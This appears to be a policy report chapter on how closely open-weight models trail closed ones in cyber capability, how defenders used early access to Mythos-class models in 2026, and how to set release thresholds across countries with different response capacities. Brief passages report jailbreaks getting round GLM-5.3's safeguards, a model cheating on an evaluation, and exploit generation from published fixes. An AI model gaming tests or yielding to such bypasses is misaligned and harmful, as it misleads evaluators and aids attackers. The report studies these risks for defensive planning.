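### How far open-weight models are behind

For most kinds of misuse, the time available to prepare ends at the latest when someone publishes an open-weight model with the dangerous capability. Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose parameters are private, by finding an older closed model with similar test scores and comparing the release dates.

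Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released 4 months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, it got as far as a model almost 7 months older. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found that Moonshot's open-weight model matched Anthropic's model on three harder networks. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published the parameters in November, about 5 months after Anthropic released its model in June.

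The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied this method to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several earlier estimates for general capability. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks.

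| Capability | Source | Period or model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| General | *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| General | *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
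| Cyber | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cyber | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 5 months |

AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities, so for biology an assessor may have only the general estimates. Claude Opus 4, the model that led Anthropic to add biological safeguards, came out in May 2025. A lag of 3 to 10 months would put open models at that level between August 2025 and March 2026, so an assessor should assume that this buffer has already ended. The lag does not measure how much such models help novices.

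### Why the measured lag can mislead

General ability can be a poor guide to dangerous ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities well below those of the leading models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that on 41 tasks that required turning a flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

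Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8 per cent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of exploiting flaws, which an attacker usually also needs to do, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4 per cent, while Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent.

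Some test scores also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model did this in an outside evaluation. Developers can train for public benchmarks, which may explain why open models lag further behind on private ones. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company.

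Other factors make the real lag shorter than the measured one. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get their best performance. Somebody may also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare. Attackers can sometimes misuse a hosted model too, as the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude showed.

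Many criminals don't need the best model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run AI agents could help criminals with many parts of their work. Low prices add to this danger. AISI estimated that a long attack attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker model, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

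For cyber capability, it is sensible to assume that 4 months are available to prepare, but an assessor should assume less if people can easily bypass the hosted model's safeguards. For a particular threat, a test against current software is better evidence than this general estimate.

### What defenders did with early access in 2026

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from general release. Anthropic instead gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. About nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

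Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August, about 20 weeks after the Mythos announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, treat this as the arrival of a similarly capable open model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. On Barry's index, the buffer ended later, because GLM-5.3 is level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a newer Mythos model by November, so the buffer lasted roughly 5 to 7 months, depending on which model marks its end.

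Glasswing was open to only about 50 firms, whereas OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme admitted thousands of verified defenders, according to LRQA's *The Defenders Window*. The Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but this number doesn't show how many they fixed or how many users installed the fixes. Moody's found that the median repair took 87 days. At that pace, if a flaw was found after the first eight weeks, most organisations would still have been exposed to it when GLM-5.3 came out.

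Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). According to notes on the website jc-aiwiki, it combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and found a large jump in the ability to exploit known flaws, but much weaker evidence of a jump in finding new ones. Other models might therefore have found some of the Glasswing flaws too. Mythos could still save defenders time by showing which flaws an attacker could use.

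Open-weight models also make it cheaper for attackers to exploit published fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Preparing the experiments cost far more, and similar attempts against Chrome failed. Even a defender who has months to find a flaw may therefore have less than a day to deliver the fix once it is published. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then distributing them faster.

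OpenAI's "defender's window" resembles Toner's buffer but places more emphasis on giving defenders advanced AI. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman describes how an OpenAI model found 13 security issues on his personal website in 15 minutes and fixed them within about an hour. However, OpenAI sells such tools, and a personal website is much easier to repair than a hospital's systems. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* warns that agents can already carry out long cyber operations with open-weight models.

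### Wasted, short and unequal buffers

Sceptics can point out that institutions often waste the time they have. On 22 June, the leaders of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Glasswing shows that defenders can use part of a buffer to prepare, but an assessor should not assume that they will. A developer that delays a release for safety should say what defenders are supposed to finish in that time, and publish how much of it they have finished. Otherwise, legitimate users may lose months of access without the delay protecting anyone.

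A buffer may also be too short even if nobody wastes it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping models that could cause catastrophes away from malicious actors indefinitely. Toner replies that this would become more intrusive and less effective as the capability gets cheaper. That is a good argument against relying on permanent restrictions, but, as she acknowledges, it doesn't show that preparation will succeed.

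Attempts to lengthen the buffer in 2026 had modest results. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the share of flaws the model could exploit on Moonshot's own test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for the previous model (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Such restraint gains little time if another developer has already published a stronger model, and a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7 per cent.

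Preparation can prevent harm even if it is unfinished when the threat arrives. If 60 per cent of hospitals have repaired a flaw by the time attackers learn to use it, only 40 per cent are exposed. Partial preparation works well against attacks that hit organisations one by one, but poorly against a pathogen that spreads from places that are not ready to those that are.

The last objection is that early access mostly helps organisations that are already well defended. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. But attackers get an open model at the same time as defenders and may adapt faster. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says a hospital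 cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Early access for a few large firms can protect many others if those firms fix widely used software. Subsidies can also widen access. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and the maintainers of open-source software. But a small town with no security specialist may be unable to act on what the tool finds, and it still has to install other people's fixes. An assessor should therefore measure preparation by the repairs such places have completed rather than by the number of organisations with access. Countries outside these programmes may have even less time to prepare.

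## Setting thresholds when countries differ in capacity

A developer that offers one model in many countries has to decide what level of response capacity to assume when it sets a danger threshold. It could use the weakest country's capacity, an average, or its own country's capacity. It could also set a separate threshold for each country, or keep a single threshold and add safeguards or aid where capacity is low.

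### Four rules applied to two countries

The two countries in the response-time model illustrate the effect of each rule. The fast country responds in 14 days and can cope with harm that takes at least 1.05 days to double. The slow country responds in 60 days and can cope only if harm takes at least 4.5 days to double. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release two capabilities. Harm from capability A would double every 2 days and harm from B every 3.5 days, so the fast country can cope with both and the slow country with neither. The table includes only harm above the limit of 100,000 compromised systems, and assumes that harm stays in the country where the developer releases the capability.

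| Rule | Shortest doubling time allowed | What the developer releases | Who bears the harm | Who forgoes the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weakest country | 4.5 days everywhere | Nothing | Nobody | Both countries |
| 2a. Average response time (37 days) | 2.8 days everywhere | B in both countries | The slow country, which passes its limit on about day 47 | Both countries, for A |
| 2b. Home country, if that is the fast one | 1.05 days everywhere | A and B in both countries | The slow country, from about day 27 with A | Nobody |
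| 3. Separate thresholds | 1.05 days in the fast country, 4.5 in the slow one | A and B in the fast country only | Nobody | The slow country |
| 4. One threshold, with safeguards or aid | 1.05 days, with conditions in the slow country | A and B in the fast country at once, and in the slow one when it meets the conditions | The slow country, if the help falls short | The slow country, until the help works |

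The weakest-country rule is the safest, but it gets stricter with every country that joins. One country with a response time of 200 days would raise the shortest allowed doubling time to 15 days for every country. The fast country would also lose any defensive use of the two capabilities.

Using the average is hard to defend, because no country has the average response time. In this example, an average-based threshold keeps A from a country that could handle it and allows B in one that can't. The home-country rule is convenient for the developer, which probably knows its own country's institutions best, but people in the slow country suffer all the excess harm without having a say.

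The fourth rule takes the most work. To make capability A tolerable, the slow country would have to respond within about 27 days, or the growth rate would have to fall by 56 per cent. For self-spreading software, owners could achieve that cut by patching 56 per cent of the vulnerable machines before the release. A combination would also work. If aid brought the response time down to 40 days, the growth rate would need to fall by only a third. The developer should release A in the slow country only after people there have demonstrated the improvement. If it releases A on a promise of aid that never arrives, the result is the same as under the home-country rule.

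### When harm crosses borders

Separate thresholds look best in the table only because of the assumption that harm stays within one country. That assumption is reasonable for some harms. A fraud ring that targets one country's mobile-money customers mostly hurts people there, and an attack on a town's water utility may affect nobody outside the town. If a country's government accepts more of this kind of risk in exchange for the model's benefits, its neighbours have little reason to object.

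Self-spreading software crosses national borders. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes two outbreaks in 2017. The WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a young researcher found a way to switch it off. NotPetya followed weeks later, and investigators traced it to a Russia-backed group. The remedy for WannaCry also crossed borders, since one person's discovery protected computers everywhere.

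A country that responds quickly can still exceed the limit if its neighbour responds slowly. Suppose a worm starts in the slow country, which has a million vulnerable systems, and doubles every 2 days until it begins to run out of targets. It reaches nearly all of them before the country responds on day 60. If one infection in every 1,000 crosses the border, the fast country receives about 1,000 separate infections. It stops each of them after 14 days, by which time one infected system has become 128. The total is about 128,000, which is over the limit.

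The fast country could halve its own response time to 7 days, which would reduce its total to about 11,000. But if it helped the slow country respond in 20 days, its total would fall to about 1,300, because the worm would have infected only about 10,000 systems in the slow country and about 10 infections would have crossed the border. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens can therefore do better by helping the slow country than by speeding up its own response.

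Contagious diseases spread between countries in the same way, through travellers instead of network connections. Most of Uganda's Bundibugyo patients in 2026 had caught the virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If 1,500 infected people had arrived instead of 15, each with as many contacts, Ugandan officials would have had to trace about 62,000 contacts from the imported cases alone.

Harm can also cross borders when its cause does not replicate itself. Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warns in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that an attack on payments, trading or access to deposits could undermine confidence, and that a disruption at one critical point could cause a much broader shock. A country whose banks send payments through a foreign network depends on how fast others repair it, so the country's own response time is the wrong figure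 to use for that harm.

### Where a model is sold and where its effects fall

Developers can't reliably enforce national thresholds by choosing where to offer their services, because that choice limits who can use a model much more than who can be harmed by it. The limits on users are also imperfect. Even though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude.

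Africa is a small market for the leading developers, but misuse of their models still reaches it. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) discusses Anthropic's September threat report on people who had used Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. The threat report's case studies included Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali.

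Refusing to sell a model with cyber capabilities in a country that is slow to respond to attacks may make that country less safe. Suppose 90 per cent of the attacks on its computers come from abroad. The refusal can prevent at most 10 per cent of the attacks, but it denies the model to every defender in the country. Sales limits make more sense for products that harm their own users, such as an unreliable medical adviser.

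No country can enforce its own threshold for open-weight models, because a model published in one country is available in all of them. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al.) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release, and calls the management of misuse a shared international interest. In practice, the publisher applies its own threshold, or its government's, to the whole world. The choice of rule therefore depends on the type of model as well as the harm.

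| Harm | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in one country, and people can repair it | Separate thresholds, if attackers are mostly local | One decision for all countries, based on the slower ones |
| Crosses borders, but people can repair it | One threshold, with safeguards and aid | Publication only after the slower countries have prepared |
| Crosses borders and is irreversible | The weakest country's threshold, with little credit for any response | No publication |

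The middle row is the most debatable. Publishers of open-weight models can reply that waiting for the slowest country achieves nothing because a rival will release something similar within months. That is sometimes true, and in those cases it matters how much preparation the slower countries can finish before the rival's release. The argument doesn't help a publisher that would be the first to release the capability.

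### Whether poorer countries are in more danger

A country's poverty doesn't reliably predict how slowly it will respond or how much danger it faces. Uganda is far poorer than most countries and still completed its first response to Ebola within two days of the alert.

Exposure often rises with income. A clinic that keeps its records on paper, for example, can't lose them to a computer worm. *The International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues says that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Georgieva cites IMF research that finds about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with roughly 40 per cent worldwide.

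Whether low exposure outweighs a slow response depends on the speed of the hazard. Suppose two countries each have a million people. In the country that responds quickly, 97 per cent use the internet, as in Australia, and in the one that responds slowly, 30 per cent do. Each user has one vulnerable device, and a worm starts on 10 devices in each country.

| The worm doubles every | Devices hit in the fast country | Devices hit in the slow country |
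|---|---|---|
| Hour | 970,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 days | About 110 | About 157,000 |

The hourly worm reaches every device in both countries within a day or two, so the more connected country suffers over three times as much damage. With the slower worm, the damage depends almost entirely on response time. A low-income country may therefore be relatively safe from the fastest attacks but badly exposed to ordinary ones that a rich country would stop.

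The available figures on ordinary crime are worrying. *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (allAfrica, 2026) summarises INTERPOL's 2026 assessment, which used information from 36 African countries. AI played a part in 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes, and 72 per cent of the countries surveyed had scam centres. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, but countries with few investigators probably still miss many cases. The same loss also hurts a poor household more than a rich one.

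Dependence on foreign systems can cancel the protection that low digital use provides. A country may have few computers but run its payments, tax records and hospital supplies through two or three foreign companies, whose systems it can't repair itself. Building a national system doesn't always solve this problem. Jani (2026) argues in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, based on research in Kenya, that policies meant to give a state control of its digital infrastructure can deepen its dependence.

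Exposure also changes as countries adopt AI. *The Impact of AI on National Cybersecurity Capacity*, a University of Oxford working paper based on consultations with experts, treats a country's adoption of AI as one source of new risk. A government that quickly moves its services online may become exposed years before it has trained enough people to respond. An assessor should estimate exposure for the period when people will use the model, not for the year of the latest survey.

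### Who received advanced cyber models in 2026

Developers and governments have so far used a mixture of the four rules, and an organisation's access has depended heavily on where it is based. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the 12 named partners in Project Glasswing were mainly US technology companies and banks, according to Chatham House. More than 40 unnamed organisations and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, but most governments and central banks did not.

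Several European finance officials almost immediately urged their US counterparts to share what they knew, PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* reported that month. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said the model could be "really bad" in the wrong hands. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had been in the programme from the start, according to Retail Banker International. European banks feared they would lack the defensive insight available to their US competitors, Payment Expert (2026) reported in May.

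Competition between developers widened access somewhat. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the European Commission and EU member states to offer support, and OpenAI gave the Commission access to its own cyber model. Anthropic then reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, and offered the EU access to Mythos.

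On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. Each partner had to meet security requirements first. The countries included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to the Free Press Journal. The reported partners included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the payment-messaging network Swift and the settlement company Euroclear.

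Anthropic chose organisations by reach, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of places. It also favours large vendors over national services, because fewer than 20 countries have 100 million inhabitants. Even an attack on Kenya's entire electricity grid would affect fewer people than that. The programme also does nothing about flaws in software written for one small country.

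Ten days after the expansion, the US export order against foreign access took Anthropic's newest models offline, but some users kept access to the older preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco kept access while ENISA lost it, and concludes that access followed the export rule and "not merit". When officials relented in late June, they first let more than 100 "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, The Business Times, 2026).

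An assessor can't infer from a country's location or wealth, or even from its government's role in an emergency, that its key institutions have the tools. In April the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped summon the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos Preview. ChinaTechNews.com's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed then went without access to the model for at least three months, while other institutions began patching.

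Chatham House sees two options for countries other than the United States and China. They can align with one of the two powers and offer its companies data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or they can coordinate with each other. It favours coordination, partly because alignment doesn't guarantee access in a crisis. ENISA lost its access less than three weeks after the article appeared, which is good evidence for that point. An assessment of an organisation's capacity should count only the tools it would still have if a foreign government withdrew access.

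Countries already have some ways to coordinate. The EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan belong to a loose network for sharing information about AI risks, though its members did not design it for political action. Chatham House proposes that they add threat reports and cross-border rapid response teams, and that a country such as Switzerland or Singapore host private emergency channels. These proposals would supply information and staff more than money. The Pandemic Fund already pays for outbreak preparedness in poorer countries.

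### The objection that weak countries lose useful tools

A threshold that depends on response capacity tends to withhold AI from poorer countries. Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026) reports Georgieva's view that this risk is "most profound" in developing economies. She estimates that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. A country that missed a gain of that size for ten years would have an economy about 5 per cent smaller than it otherwise would.

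Most of these countries also cannot build a substitute. Public debt is high across much of the developing world, and the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that governments have little money for costly AI industries of their own. It argues that their opportunity lies in adopting AI made elsewhere. A strict national threshold would limit that adoption.

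One reply is that most of the benefit doesn't require the dangerous capability. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends affordable "small AI", built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages, and points out that weak electricity supplies, skills and institutions limit what a country gains from access alone. A farmer who wants advice on crop disease doesn't need a model that can hack into a power company. Developers can therefore withhold the dangerous capability and still provide useful AI, if they can separate the two.

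In cybersecurity, developers often can't separate defensive uses from offensive ones, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. An outright ban in a country with weak institutions would therefore also deny its defenders a tool for finding flaws. It would be better to give vetted defenders there access on the same terms as defenders elsewhere, and to fund the installation of the repairs they recommend. Vetting takes time and money, and if developers charge applicants for it, the smallest organisations will drop out first.

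### The objection that weak countries become testing grounds

The opposite complaint is that companies may try out risky products in places where regulators are weak and lawsuits are rare. Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026) describes a debate ranging from optimism about leapfrogging older technologies to warnings of a new extraction economy, in which outsiders take the value and leave the costs behind. The home-country rule is most open to this complaint because it exposes people to a hazard that their own institutions can't stop.

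Poor detection makes such a trial more dangerous than it looks, because a developer that hears of few incidents may conclude that the product is ready for wider release.

Developers can answer that a staged release has to start somewhere, and refusing to start in poor countries would bring back the first objection. That answer works only if early users get the benefits and the same safeguards as later ones. A risky release should normally start where people would notice harm soonest, which will rarely be the country with the weakest institutions. If there is a good reason to start in such a country, such as a medical tool for a disease found mainly there, the developer should pay for monitoring and agree in advance how to compensate anyone the release harms.

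In 2026, American organisations received advanced cyber models first, which supports the complaint about exclusion much more than the complaint about experiments. A country could still have grounds for both complaints if its people get consumer products with little local oversight while its security teams wait for the tools they need.

Both objections raise the question of who may accept a risk on a country's behalf. Gandhi and colleagues note that attitudes to risk vary between communities and cultures, and recommend developing and piloting their country assessments within representative governance structures. A developer that consults nobody imposes its own attitude to risk. A government's consent is not always enough, because state propaganda institutions were among those responsible for the misuse in Anthropic's September report, and because no government can consent for its neighbours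 to harm that crosses the border. Also consulting hospitals, banks, consumer groups and independent security specialists would give a fairer picture of who expects to gain and who expects to be harmed.

### Recording the decision

A written record allows a reviewer to check a threshold decision and to see when it no longer holds. It needs six entries:

1. **Subject.** The capability, the model version, the hazard and the countries concerned, and whether the model is hosted or open-weight.
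2. **Reach.** Whether the harm can cross borders or become permanent, and which other countries it could affect.
3. **Response.** Each country's response time, including its slowest region and slowest cases, with the date and source of each figure.
4. **Rule.** The rule and threshold chosen, who bears the remaining harm, who forgoes the benefit, and whom the developer consulted.
5. **Conditions.** The safeguards and aid required, who pays for them, and the result that people must demonstrate before release.
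6. **Expiry.** The date on which the decision lapses, and the events that reopen it sooner.

The assumptions should be specific enough to turn out wrong. For capability A in the slow country, the record might state that the harm doubles no faster than every 2 days, that 95 per cent of responses take less than 26 days, and that the model stays on the developer's own machines. Any of these events should then reopen the decision:

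- A real event of the same kind doubles faster than every 2 days.
- A response or a realistic exercise takes longer than 26 days.
- The response team loses staff or funding.
- A near miss shows a route to harm that the record left out.
- Somebody finds a reliable way round the safeguards.
- Another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same capability.
- A government order cuts off the defenders' access.

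An expiry date is necessary even if none of these happens. Gandhi and colleagues describe their framework as an assessment at one point in time, but the conditions it measures keep changing. Six months might be a sensible limit for a cyber capability, since open-weight models have recently matched leading ones in about that time.

The record should also name someone with the power to restrict the model during the review. Nobody has that power over an open-weight model, so its record should instead state, before publication, what extra help the slower countries will receive if an assumption fails and who has agreed to pay for it.
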